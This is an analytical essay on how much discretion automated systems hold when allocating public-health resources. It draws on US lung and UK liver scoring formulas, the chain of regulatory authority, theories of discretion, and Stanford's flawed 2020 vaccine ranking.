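# How much discretion to give automated systems that allocate public-health resources

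## Automated allocation and who authorises it

Public-health systems ration what they cannot supply to everyone. In the United States, about 100,000 people are waiting for an organ at any given time, while surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). The country has used computers to rank patients waiting for organs for about forty years. Governments also use computers to help ration tests, medicines and hours of home care.

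An automated allocator is a computer system that ranks or selects who receives a scarce public resource. The term covers both simple points tables and machine-learning models. How much authority a legislature or agency can safely give such a system depends partly on how much of the allocation the system determines by itself and on who decided the rest.

### The parts of an allocator

An automated system that ranks candidates usually starts with inputs such as each person's age, blood type or distance from the donor. A rating scale converts each input into points. The system then multiplies each rating by a weight, which sets how much that rating counts relative to the others. It adds the weighted ratings into a composite score and ranks the candidates by that score.

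A system of this kind has allocated donor lungs in the US since March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the country's organ-sharing policy, gives each candidate a score out of 100 for each donor. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the weights in force since May 2026. A candidate can earn up to 23.61 points each for urgency, expected survival after the transplant, and being a child or a past living donor. They can also earn up to 14.17 points for biological traits that make a match hard to find and 15 for being close to the donor hospital.

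Hall and Ortiz are hypothetical adults who could both accept a lung from a donor with blood type O. Their points follow OPTN's formulas. Neither earns points for past organ donation, height or immune sensitivity.

| Input | Hall | Points | Ortiz | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive in the next 365 without a transplant | 180 | 4.04 | 330 | 0.36 |
| Predicted days alive in the 1,826 after a transplant | 1,300 | 16.81 | 1,500 | 19.39 |
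| Blood type | O | 4.72 | A | 0.29 |
| Nautical miles from the donor hospital | 400 | 12.75 | 50 | 14.70 |
| Composite score | | 38.32 | | 34.74 |

Hall comes first. If the two had tied, the one who had waited longer would have gone ahead, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that supervises the network. The computer repeats the calculation for every organ, so there is no standing queue. The list it produces for one donated organ is called a match run (UNOS, *Is it really a list*).

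The rating scales deserve as much attention as the weights. If *d* is the predicted number of days a candidate will live without a transplant, the candidate's urgency points are 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24. A candidate with half a year to live therefore gets (5 − 1)/24, or one sixth, of the maximum, and most of the points go only to people very near death. Somebody chose this curve. A straight line with the same weight would have given that candidate half the maximum and ranked many patients differently.

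### Four kinds of allocator

In a fixed formula, people set every point value in advance. The blood-type points above work this way, as did the rules some states used in 2020 to allocate scarce antibody treatments for COVID-19. The law professor Diane Hoffmann describes those rules in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*. Their logic was explicit, and opponents could challenge it in court. But explicit rules did not guarantee accuracy. When states rechecked in 2023 who still qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, a combination of rule-based software, programming errors, flawed data and weak oversight improperly removed hundreds of thousands of people.

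A statistical prediction is fitted to the records of past patients. A committee can choose the inputs, but the fit determines how much each one affects the prediction. The lung score is a fixed formula that includes two such predictions, which estimate survival from inputs such as oxygen needs and the distance a patient can walk in six minutes.

An optimiser searches possible combinations of people and resources for the one with the highest total on some objective, the quantity its designers want to increase, rather than scoring people one at a time. This method suits kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible swap donors, and a computer looks for the best set of swaps. The definitions collected by the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance extend the term "match run" to generating these exchanges. People still set the objective and the limits, but whether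 one patient gets a kidney can depend on how all the other patients and donors can be matched.

A learning system changes its own rule as results come in, and a language-model system reads records and produces a recommendation without a written formula. Designers choose the training and instructions, but much of what would be a weight or rating scale in the lung score is only implicit in the model.

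Most allocators with real authority today are fixed formulas or statistical predictions. Organ matching still worked this way in October 2026, when ABC News described an automated system that ranks possible recipients by priority and a transplant team that rules on each offer. There is no public count of allocators by kind, so this judgement rests on descriptions of systems like this one and on what health agencies report about their AI. Some borderline cases are disputed. Hoffmann reports a class action alleging that UnitedHealth Group, a private insurer, used an AI program to deny care under Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the defendants to disclose the program's error rates. The plaintiffs put the rate at 90 percent, but that figure is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed, and people presumably appeal the worst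 denials most often.

### The chain of authority in US organ allocation

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 called for a national system to match organs and patients "through the use of computers and in accordance with established medical criteria" (statutory text, reproduced by FindLaw). Congress left the writing of those criteria to the national transplant network.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was slow to regulate the organ transplant network, as the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025) recounts. HHS issued no rule on the network's structure until 1998, and Congress delayed that rule twice before it took effect in March 2000. Until then, the network was governed only by the statute and its contract. HHS had wanted its Secretary to take a leading part in making policy. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the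 nonprofit that ran the network under contract, objected, and the amended rule instead had the Secretary review policies the network had already adopted.

Under that rule (eCFR, *Allocation of organs*), the network's board of directors develops the allocation policies, subject to a list of aims that includes avoiding waste and promoting patients' access. For years UNOS and the network had the same board, but in 2025 the members elected a separate one, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). The new board has 35 seats, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System*. Expert committees under the board, including one for lungs, work out the attributes, scales and weights and consult the public before the board votes. The board can move faster in an emergency, as it did with the lung weights in November 2025.

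The formula then goes into software. UNOS still operates the matching system, under a contract that HRSA awarded in December 2025. When a donor becomes available, one of 55 regional organ procurement organisations enters the details, and the system produces the match run. The organisation then makes offers in the order of the list. The transplant team, including the surgeon, can accept or refuse an offer, and the federal rule requires the board to preserve their power to refuse.

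On paper, authority runs directly from Congress to the operating theatre, but the network's policies have less legal force than this suggests. A network policy binds as federal law only if the Secretary approves it and publishes it in the Federal Register. The Congressional Research Service found in February 2025 that the Secretary had approved none of the current policies, so HRSA considered them voluntary. Hospitals follow the policies, including the formula that ranks patients, largely because of their membership agreement with the network. They must belong to the network to take part in the transplant system, members promise to obey its policies, and the network can discipline or expel those that do not.

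### Where people make the choices

Automated allocation involves discretionary choices at four stages: setting the aims, choosing the weights, making the estimates and deciding individual cases. Hall and Ortiz show how much depends on each choice.

Congress and HHS set the aims. If they had asked only for the longest survival after transplant, Ortiz would have come first, with 1,500 predicted days against 1,300. The committee and the board set the weights and the rating scales. Type O candidates get extra points because they can accept organs from fewer donors. Ortiz would lead by 34.45 to 33.60 if blood type had no weight. Valapour and colleagues call the score modular because policymakers can adjust each component's share as the values of the lung transplant community change.

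Statisticians produce the estimates, and an error in them can matter as much as a change of values. If the model overstated Hall's survival after transplant by 280 days, the correct ranking would put Ortiz first. Neither patient could detect such an error from the published weights.

The formula only partly determines who gets an organ, because the patient's hospital decides whether to accept each offer. Hall's surgeon may judge the lung too damaged, and the offer then passes to Ortiz. Hospitals also decide much earlier whom to put on the waiting list, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the network prescribes no particular criteria for that decision. ABC News cites a study of kidney patients that found about a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly a patient gets a transplant, partly because some surgeons accept organs that others refuse.

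### Why legislatures delegate

Delegation is the transfer of decision authority from one body, which economists and political scientists call the principal, to another that acts on its behalf, the agent. Most bodies in organ allocation are both. The network's board, for example, is an agent of HHS and the principal of its lung committee. The standard worry about a human agent is that it has its own interests and knows things the principal does not. UNOS's campaign against a stronger role for the Secretary fits that worry well. A fixed formula has no interests, but it can still depart from what Congress wanted if the people who wrote it misread Congress's aims or measured them badly.

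The most obvious reason to delegate authority is expertise. Few legislators could say how many points a patient should get for a failing lung. Before it was amended in 2023, the statute required the network to be a private nonprofit with expertise in organ procurement and transplantation.

Legislation also tends to move more slowly than allocation rules change. The Congressional Research Service counts no substantive transplant legislation between the 110th Congress, which ended in January 2009, and the 118th, which passed the *Securing the U.S. Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Act* (2023). In 2023, the network replaced its method of allocating lungs in March and corrected the blood-type points in September. If Congress had kept control of the formula, it would have had to find time to make that correction itself.

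Legislators may also delegate to avoid blame. Any ranking of patients leaves some to die, and a member of Congress who had voted for the weights would have to defend them to the families. This motive is harder to document, since few politicians admit to it, but the history of the 1984 Act is consistent with it. When a proposal that public insurance should pay for anti-rejection drugs met strong opposition, Congress dropped it and asked a task force to study the matter. Senator Orrin Hatch defended the task force as a way to examine "complex and challenging questions", including who should pay for the operations. Congress was probably both deferring to experts and avoiding a dispute. It still became involved in a later one, when it delayed the HHS rule after UNOS's president had warned that the new policy would cause deaths and force smaller transplant centres to close.

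### How fast US health agencies are adding AI

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. HHS listed 163 uses in 2023 and 271 in 2024. In 2025 it listed 447, the most of any agency in the inventory, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total grew by about 65 percent each year. Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS* reports that in the latest year uses rose 148 percent at the Food and Drug Administration, 87 percent at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 78 percent at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, and 51 percent at the National Institutes of Health.

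These are counts of entries, and an entry may be a chatbot for a dozen staff or a system that affects millions of claims. Some of the rise may come from new reporting rules. The totals for the whole government are also uncertain. GovExec reports growth of 105 percent in 2025, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 percent, because GovExec starts from 1,757 uses in 2024 and Brookings from roughly 2,100.

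Few of the AI uses that HHS lists allocate anything. Generative AI and language processing are the most common tools at the four agencies, and Brookings classes only 89 of the department's uses, a fifth, as supporting health and medical services. FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* found that over half were still pilots or at an earlier stage, and that a small portion were "agentic" tools, which carry out tasks with little human help. Its examples include drafting research reports and answering staff questions about ethics rules. Legislatures delegate because they lack time, and parts of the department are short of it too. Its civil rights office gave "staffing shortages" as the reason for two pilots, and Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health went from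 82 uses to 124 while losing more than 4,000 staff in about a year.

The inventory flagged 445 uses across the government as "high-impact" in 2025, but the test for that label has become narrower. In 2024 agencies had to flag certain systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Since 2025 a system's output must be the "principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings traced 32 uses that lost their flag between the two years, more than half of them because agencies said they were not the principal basis for a decision. An agency could argue the same about a ranked list that a person reviews before acting, even if the reviewer nearly always follows it. Meanwhile HHS has announced plans to use AI to speed up drug approvals, grant review and the adjudication of Medicare and Medicaid claims, which are much closer to deciding who gets what.

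## What discretion is and whether a formula can hold it

Discretion is the freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules permit. The surgeon who may accept or refuse a lung for Hall has it, and so did the board that set the weight on urgency. It is harder to say whether the software that applies the weights has any, and the answer affects whom a patient can hold responsible for the ranking.

### Strong and weak discretion

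In "The Model of Rules" (1967), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of "discretion". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate them with a sergeant and an umpire. A sergeant ordered to pick any five soldiers has strong discretion, because the orders set no standard for the choice. A sergeant ordered to pick the five most experienced soldiers has only weak discretion, because the orders set a standard, though applying it takes judgement. Dworkin also called discretion weak when nobody can overturn a decision, as when an umpire rules that a runner reached second base before the ball. Even with strong discretion, a sergeant who picks five soldiers out of spite deserves criticism, although the choice disobeys no order.

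Room to choose among permitted outcomes is closest to Dworkin's strong sense of discretion. Suppose a sergeant is ordered to pick the most experienced team. If "experienced" means years of service, only one team is right, and finding it takes judgment but involves no choice among permitted outcomes. If the order leaves open whether experience means years served or patrols completed, the sergeant has to choose between two permitted readings and has strong discretion on that point. Laws on allocation often leave similar gaps. The phrase "established medical criteria" in the 1984 transplant Act rules out ranking patients by wealth but allows many different weights for urgency.

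Judgement is the skill of applying a standard that no checklist captures. A radiologist who estimates the size of a tumour uses a lot of judgement but has no freedom to prefer a different answer. Authority is the right to make a binding decision. A clerk who must license every applicant who meets the conditions has authority but no discretion. People can also have discretion without authority. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes software developers at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines who have no formal power to decide anything, yet in practice steer much of the agency's software. An error is an outcome that the rules do not permit, such as a score of 2.36 points where the policy gives 23.6. It may change who gets a lung, but it is not a choice among permitted options.

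### Rules and standards

Lawmakers largely determine how discretion works when they choose between a rule and a standard. A rule, such as "do not drive above 120 kilometres an hour", fixes the law's content beforehand. A standard, such as "do not drive dangerously", leaves that content open until someone has to decide a case. In organ allocation, a points table is a rule, and "give the organ to whoever needs it most" is a standard.

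Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between rules and standards largely as a matter of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, and standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. A rule is written only once, but a standard has to be interpreted in every case, so rules have the advantage when there are thousands of similar cases. Suppose experts need 3,000 hours to write a formula, while a panel would need two hours to rank the candidates for each organ. The formula saves time after 1,500 transplants, which American surgeons perform in less than two weeks.

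Kaplow also separated when a law's content is decided from how complex that content is. The lung score, with its exponential curve for urgency, is a complicated rule, and "save the most lives" is a simple standard. A long formula can therefore leave as little discretion at the moment of decision as a short one. Its length mostly reflects how many choices people made earlier. Those people could not foresee every case, so a rule will usually cover some cases it should not and miss some it should.

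### From the front desk to the software

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that policy is "actually made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers", the officials who deal directly with the public, such as welfare workers and police officers. They carry out rules that do not cover everything, and they are short of time, so their working habits determine what people get.

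Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers changed the work of such officials in the Netherlands. Those who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants and had enormous leeway. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused students who arrived by car. In the mid-1960s, computers began to store records and print letters. Whenever the agency automated one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officers did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in the forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

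Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, staff no longer type in the cases either, and mainly build, link and maintain the systems. Speeding fines moved to this model. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographed the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and a missing sign no longer reduced it.

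Officials lost much of their power to act on prejudice, which helped women applying for grants. But the people who turned the law into software now had to decide what its vague terms meant. The designers of the student-grant system chose what looked like one of several permitted readings of the rules on travel expenses, but an administrative court ruled that their reading was wrong.

A law is easier to automate when it already has an if-then form than when it lists interests for an official to weigh. US organ allocation is harder to automate because the federal rule lists aims without assigning them weights.

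The change has since gone much further. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77 percent of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Ministers and senior managers kept the formal authority to approve changes, but in both systems programmers had added to old software for so long that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules. Front-line officials also kept some discretion, since they could still choose how to enter a case. The Dutch researchers Jorna and Wagenaar concluded in 2007 that computers had concealed discretion instead of moving it.

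Other work has asked what changes when agencies use AI. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, introduced the term "artificial discretion" to help public managers decide whether and how to use AI to support or replace an official's discretion. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) also argues that AI does more than restrict discretion. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that managers can use an algorithm to control front-line staff, and that US law has not settled when such an algorithm binds the officials who decide cases. This work is mostly conceptual, and it adds the possibility that no person, not even a system's designer, makes some of the choices.

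### The argument that a fixed formula has no discretion

Many people would say that a formula cannot have discretion because people made every choice beforehand. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. To have discretion is to be able to choose among permitted outcomes.
2. Given the same inputs, a fixed formula always produces the same ranking.
3. People chose everything else that determines the ranking, including the rating scales and weights, before the case arose.
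4. Choosing a rule amounts to choosing its results.
5. The discretion therefore belonged to those people, and the formula has none.

The argument rests mostly on the claim that people had already settled the question, and less on the formula's consistency. A machine-learning model can be just as consistent once its training ends, although no person chose its weights. And if consistency ruled out discretion, an official who always treated like cases alike would have none.

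That claim is most secure for a fixed points table or a simple formula. In December 2020 the US government used software called Tiberius to divide COVID-19 vaccine among the states. According to an official's account reported by VentureBeat, the software took the expected supply, subtracted a safety stock and split the rest by population. Once the numbers were entered, there was nothing left to choose. But people had already chosen to share by population rather than by infections, and to rely on census figures, which undercount Black men in particular. Using census data may not have felt like a choice, but other options existed.

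It is harder to tell who exercises discretion when statisticians re-estimate a model's coefficients on new data. Suppose a model scores urgency as 0.04 for each year of age plus 0.3 for each litre of oxygen a patient needs per minute. A 60-year-old on 2 litres scores 3.0 and ranks above a 45-year-old on 3 litres, who scores 2.7. Statisticians then refit the model to newer records, and the coefficients become 0.02 and 0.5. The younger patient now ranks first, with 2.4 against 2.2, though nobody decided to favour younger patients. The same thing can happen when statisticians re-estimate the score that ranks liver patients in Britain. People still choose what the model predicts and which years of records to use, and discretion stays with people as long as someone who can reject an update reviews each one. If updates install automatically, the last person to exercise discretion was whoever set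 them up that way.

The argument weakens further for a system that learns its own weights. Suppose a health department lets such a system distribute 1,000 infection tests a day between two towns and rewards it for each infection found. It begins with 500 tests in each, which find 15 infections in one town and 10 in the other. It then sends most of the tests to the first town and collects less information about the second. The department chose the reward and the learning method but not the split, which it could not have known in advance. If the law requires only finding infections, the system is like the sergeant who must pick the most experienced soldiers, with one standard to apply, however difficult that is. If the law also requires fair coverage and nobody has said how much that counts, the system's split settles that question.

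People may settle even less in advance when a language model interprets the policy. Suppose a hospital gives one a staff list and a policy of vaccinating "those at highest risk". The phrase could mean the people likeliest to catch the virus or the people likeliest to die of it. The policy is a standard, and the model's output gives it specific meaning at the moment of decision, as the decisions of Lipsky's officials did. The company that trained the model influenced how it handles such phrases, but nobody there was deciding who should get this hospital's vaccine. The output may not even be consistent, since a small change in the wording of the request could change it. The hospital can make this choice itself by writing the intended meaning into its instructions, and the more it specifies, the closer it comes to writing a rule.

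In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI in public administration often resembles an indifferent street-level bureaucrat more than a neutral tool. She also warns of uniformity. Officials would interpret "highest risk" somewhat differently, so an applicant who met a harsh one might do better elsewhere. If every office used the same model, the applicant could face the same bad interpretation at all of them.

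Some people would reserve the word "discretion" for someone who can be held responsible for a choice, and judges have disagreed about whether a machine's output is a decision at all. A legislature doesn't need to settle these questions to decide how much authority to grant. It needs to know whether more than one outcome was still permitted when the system ran, and whether any person had chosen between them.

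### Stanford's vaccine ranking

The claim that choosing a rule means choosing its results is hardest to defend when the results surprise the people who chose the rule. This happened in December 2020 at Stanford Medicine, a private hospital system in California that had 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for its first round.

Stanford ranked its staff by a score from 0 to 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Employees earned points for being 65 or older, or 25 or younger. The score also depended on state guidelines and on three measures of how common COVID-19 and testing were in each job or department. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) noted that two of these measures, "prevalence" and "percent positive", seem oddly similar. The formula may therefore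 have counted much the same thing twice.

Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors in training. Many of them treated COVID-19 patients, but only seven were in the first round of vaccinations. The list included some senior doctors who had worked from home since March, according to a letter from the chief residents quoted in Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020).

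Residents heard that they ranked low both because they were young and because they had no assigned location to enter into the calculation, as Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) also reported. If the missing location lowered their scores, that was an error, because Stanford meant to account for where people worked. Stanford chose how much weight to give age. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, mentioned only age. She said the formula placed most residents within the first 10,000 doses, and the leaders "did not recognize" that almost none would be in the first 5,000.

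The weight on age probably reflected a choice between preventing deaths and preventing infections. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, judged that the formula was meant more to prevent deaths. The Harvard epidemiologist Andrew Beam told them that the basic mistake was to ignore whether older staff were treating COVID-19 patients. He is clearly right if the aim is to prevent infections, but less clearly so if it is to prevent deaths among staff. Suppose a 68-year-old doctor working from home has a 2 percent chance of infection and a 1.5 percent chance of dying if infected, while the figures for a young resident are 20 percent and 0.02 percent. The older doctor's risk of death is then 3 in 10,000 and the resident's is 0.4 in 10,000. A hospital could defend vaccinating the older doctor first if it cared only about staff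 deaths, but not if it wanted to stop infections or keep its wards open. Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, similarly told The Stanford Daily that different weights would have put different groups at the back.

When residents protested on 18 December, an official told them that "our algorithm" clearly had not worked. The formula used no machine learning, and people had written all of its rules. In Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021), the journalist Karen Hao, who investigated the case, suggested that the excuse appeals because people tend to think of an algorithm as separate from human decisions, and therefore unbiased. The surprise was probably genuine as well, because the residents, who were most likely to notice the problem, had taken no part in the decision. In Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers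 at Back of Line*, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in medical algorithms, objected to leaders talking "as if the algorithm has a mind of its own" when they had designed it.

The leaders also had chances to catch the problem. Beam suggested they could have asked staff for their age, job and level of training and looked at the resulting list. The chief residents wrote that the leaders had found the error on Tuesday 15 December and gone ahead anyway. Sehgal declined to comment on that, and said lists meant for review had gone out and been taken as final. On either account, somebody could have stopped the list. Choosing a rule is not quite the same as choosing its results, but people who could have checked the results and did not are still responsible for them. This is harder to say of people who choose a learning system whose results depend on data that do not yet exist.

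Stanford dropped the score and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk, which replaced a rule with a standard and returned discretion to people closer to the wards. By the following Monday, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose. UCSF Medical Center, in San Francisco, had avoided the problem with a simpler rule that put everyone who worked in high-risk areas, including cleaners, into one priority group. At least some of them got their appointments by lottery. Just over half of the first 896 people UCSF vaccinated were nurses and residents.

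### Who could have chosen otherwise, and when

To find where the discretion lay in an allocation, take one result and list what would have changed it. For each item, ask who could have chosen otherwise and until when, and check that the rules allowed the alternative. If the rules required the alternative, the item is an error. For a resident whom Stanford left out, the answers are roughly these:

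| What would have changed the result | Who could have chosen otherwise | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming to prevent infections before deaths | Hospital leaders and the formula's designers | They set the weights |
| Giving age less weight | Hospital leaders and the formula's designers | The list went out |
| Recording where residents worked (an error, if the gap lowered their scores) | The formula's designers | They calculated the scores |
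| Holding the list back for correction | Hospital leaders | Vaccination began on 18 December |

The middle column lists people in every row, so the formula had no discretion of its own. The system that divides tests between two towns does have discretion, because nobody chose the split, although the health department could have chosen another reward or kept the system switched off. Nobody chose what "highest risk" means either when a language model interprets the phrase without further instructions. Where the middle column is empty, the agency has left the choice to the system, whether or not it meant to.

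## Statutory aims that are incomplete or in conflict

An automated system can exercise discretion only where the law leaves a gap. Most laws on allocation leave several gaps because they set out a partly known objective, which is an aim stated so incompletely that several different objectives are consistent with it. Whoever builds the allocator has to choose one of these objectives. If the choice departs from the aims of the law or the public, it is a misspecification, and the allocator will rank people wrongly even if all its predictions are accurate.

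### Four ways an aim can be incomplete

A law can omit a factor. For example, a law that requires hospitals to vaccinate their staff in order of risk does not settle whether a nurse who looks after a frail parent should go before one who lives alone. The text does not show whether the lawmakers thought home circumstances irrelevant, left the question to the hospitals or never considered it.

A law can set several aims without specifying how to weigh them against each other. Suppose a health department has 100 doses of a medicine and must both save lives and treat town and country equally. In the town, one dose in 20 saves a life, and in the country, one in 25. Sending every dose to the town saves five lives on average, while splitting them evenly saves 4.5. Since the law sets no weights, the department has to decide whether equal treatment justifies saving half a life fewer on average.

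When a law names an aim that nobody can measure directly, designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. An agency that wants to give home care to the people who need it most might rank applicants by the hours of care they received last year. That proxy understates the need of anyone who went without help.

Circumstances can also change after lawmakers write the aim. Early in an epidemic it makes sense to reserve tests for people who have been abroad. Once the infection is spreading within the country, the same rule misses most cases.

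Gaps in a statute's aims are harmless when every permitted reading produces the same ranking. One can check this by ranking two candidates under each reading. If their order changes, someone has to choose between the readings.

### The US organ rule, item by item

The federal rule on organ allocation (42 CFR 121.8) lists requirements for every allocation policy, along with performance goals. Most of these requirements and goals leave something unspecified.

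| Item | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| *Requirements* | |
| Sound medical judgement | Whose judgement counts when doctors disagree |
| The best use of donated organs | Whether "best" means most lives saved, most years gained or something else |
| Hospitals' ability to decline an offer | Little |
| A specific policy for each type of organ | Little |
| Avoiding waste and futile transplants, promoting patients' access and efficient placement | How much waste is acceptable for better access, and how short a survival makes a transplant futile |
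| Periodic review | How often |
| Procedures to promote compliance | Which procedures |
| No reliance on where candidates live or are listed, except as far as the requirements on medical judgement, use, hospitals' choice, organ type and waste demand it | How much efficiency justifies how much weight on distance |
| *Performance goals* | |
| Standard minimum criteria for joining and leaving the waiting list | Which criteria |
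| Ranking patients from most to least medically urgent | How far other aims may displace urgency |
| Sharing organs over as broad an area as feasible | What is feasible |
| Smaller differences between transplant programmes | Which differences, and how small |

These aims can conflict. Ranking the two hypothetical lung patients by urgency favours Hall, while ranking them by "best use", read as the longest survival, favours Ortiz. The rule makes the goals subject to the requirements but doesn't assign a number to any of them. A lung score that gave urgency up to 40 points instead of 23.61 would probably also comply with the rule.

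Distance raises the same problem, because a candidate's proximity to the donor hospital depends on where the candidate is listed. The board can defend awarding 15 points for proximity as a way to place organs efficiently, but nothing in the rule justifies 15 points rather than 5 or 25.

The section also omits several factors that people often think relevant, namely adults' age, their quality of life, whether they once donated an organ, and whether their own behaviour contributed to their illness. The network filled one of these gaps when it gave lung candidates points for past living donation. It could defend that choice as part of the "equitable" allocation that the rule requires, though the word is broad enough to cover almost any factor. A critic could reply that Congress or the Department of Health and Human Services should decide which personal histories earn priority for an organ. A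 defender could answer that the board consults the public first and can correct a mistake faster than Congress or the department can.

### How the British liver score works

British liver allocation better illustrates proxies and changing circumstances, because its designers chose a single objective and the results are well documented. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need.

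The designers compared three principles. Need favours the patient who would die soonest without a transplant, utility favours the one who would live longest after it, and benefit favours the one for whom the transplant makes the largest difference. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in simulations the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the patient population. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* accordingly gives the expected results as more life-years from each year's livers and fewer deaths on the list. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also lists transparency and fairer access among the scheme's purposes, but none of these descriptions ranks the aims.

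The Transplant Benefit Score puts the benefit principle into numbers. For each patient and each donated liver, one statistical model predicts how many days the patient would live over the next five years with that liver, and another predicts how many they would live over the same period on the waiting list. The score is the first prediction minus the second. A patient predicted to live 1,600 days with the transplant and 600 without it scores 1,000. The models use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* The computer then offers the liver to compatible patients in descending order of score.

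The score applies to livers from donors who died by brain-death criteria, but transplant centres still choose the recipients of most livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Some patients also need a transplant for reasons that a survival prediction cannot capture, such as an itch so severe that they cannot sleep. A random draw sends these patients about one in ten of the livers that reach the main adult list, or 491 of 4,910 according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), and they receive offers by waiting time. The designers could not put these patients' suffering on the same scale as survival, so they gave it a fixed share of the organs, which still implicitly weighs it against survival.

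### Why older patients score higher

A modelling study from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, published in 2024, found that a score based on life-years favoured older patients over younger ones, even though the young have more years to gain. The researchers took blood results and ages from patients assessed there between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. They combined these with representative synthetic data and calculated the scores the patients would have received.

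Patients aged 60 or over were as ill as those aged 25 to 49, with both groups having a median score of 56 on UKELD, the British measure of liver disease severity. Yet the median benefit score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger. An older patient at the 25th percentile of their group (1,116) still outscored a younger patient at the 75th percentile of theirs (1,095).

Older and younger patients' scores differ mainly because of their predicted survival without a transplant. The median was 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. With a transplant, the medians were 1,599 and 1,573 days. Subtracting these medians gives a gain of 1,336 days for older patients and 712 for younger ones. These gains are close to the median scores, though the difference between two medians need not equal the median gain. Of the older group's 624-day lead, 598 days come from the prediction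 without a transplant and 26 from the prediction with one.

The liver transplant score is meant to measure benefit, but it mostly measures need. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace this to the score's five-year limit on predicted survival. Most patients survive for five years after a transplant, so their predicted survival with a transplant is almost always just under five years and hardly affects the ranking.

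The effect of age was large enough to override severity. In the Edinburgh model, some older patients could reach a score likely to bring a liver offer while their disease was still too mild for the waiting list (a UKELD below 49), but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach that score. The scoring systems used in the US and by Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, did not rank patients by age in this way.

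Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham whom Narayanan and colleagues quote from a *Financial Times* investigation, said that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. That was probably too strong as a general claim, since adults under 40 received 78 of 556 livers when NHS Blood and Transplant simulated the version of the score that it later recommended. But NHS figures support the complaint about delay. Younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60, according to a BBC report cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*.

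It matters whether the objective or the prediction is at fault. If a 65-year-old would die much sooner than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, the ranking follows from the five-year objective, and anyone who dislikes it should change the objective. If not, the score is inaccurate. The Edinburgh researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. The method that NHS Blood and Transplant described in 2021 makes this plausible. Few patients are still waiting after two years, because most have had a transplant, died or left the list, so there is little evidence on survival without a transplant in years three to five. Patients also tend to get a transplant when they are very ill. Dropping them from the data at that point would make waiting look safer than it is, so the analysts used statistical weights to correct for this.

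### What a longer horizon would change

The scheme's stated aim was to gain more life-years, and it used days gained within five years as a proxy. The designers chose five years because they had enough data for that period but not for a longer one. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the limit would understate how much younger patients gain. Narayanan and colleagues quote the objection and note that later versions of the score kept the limit.

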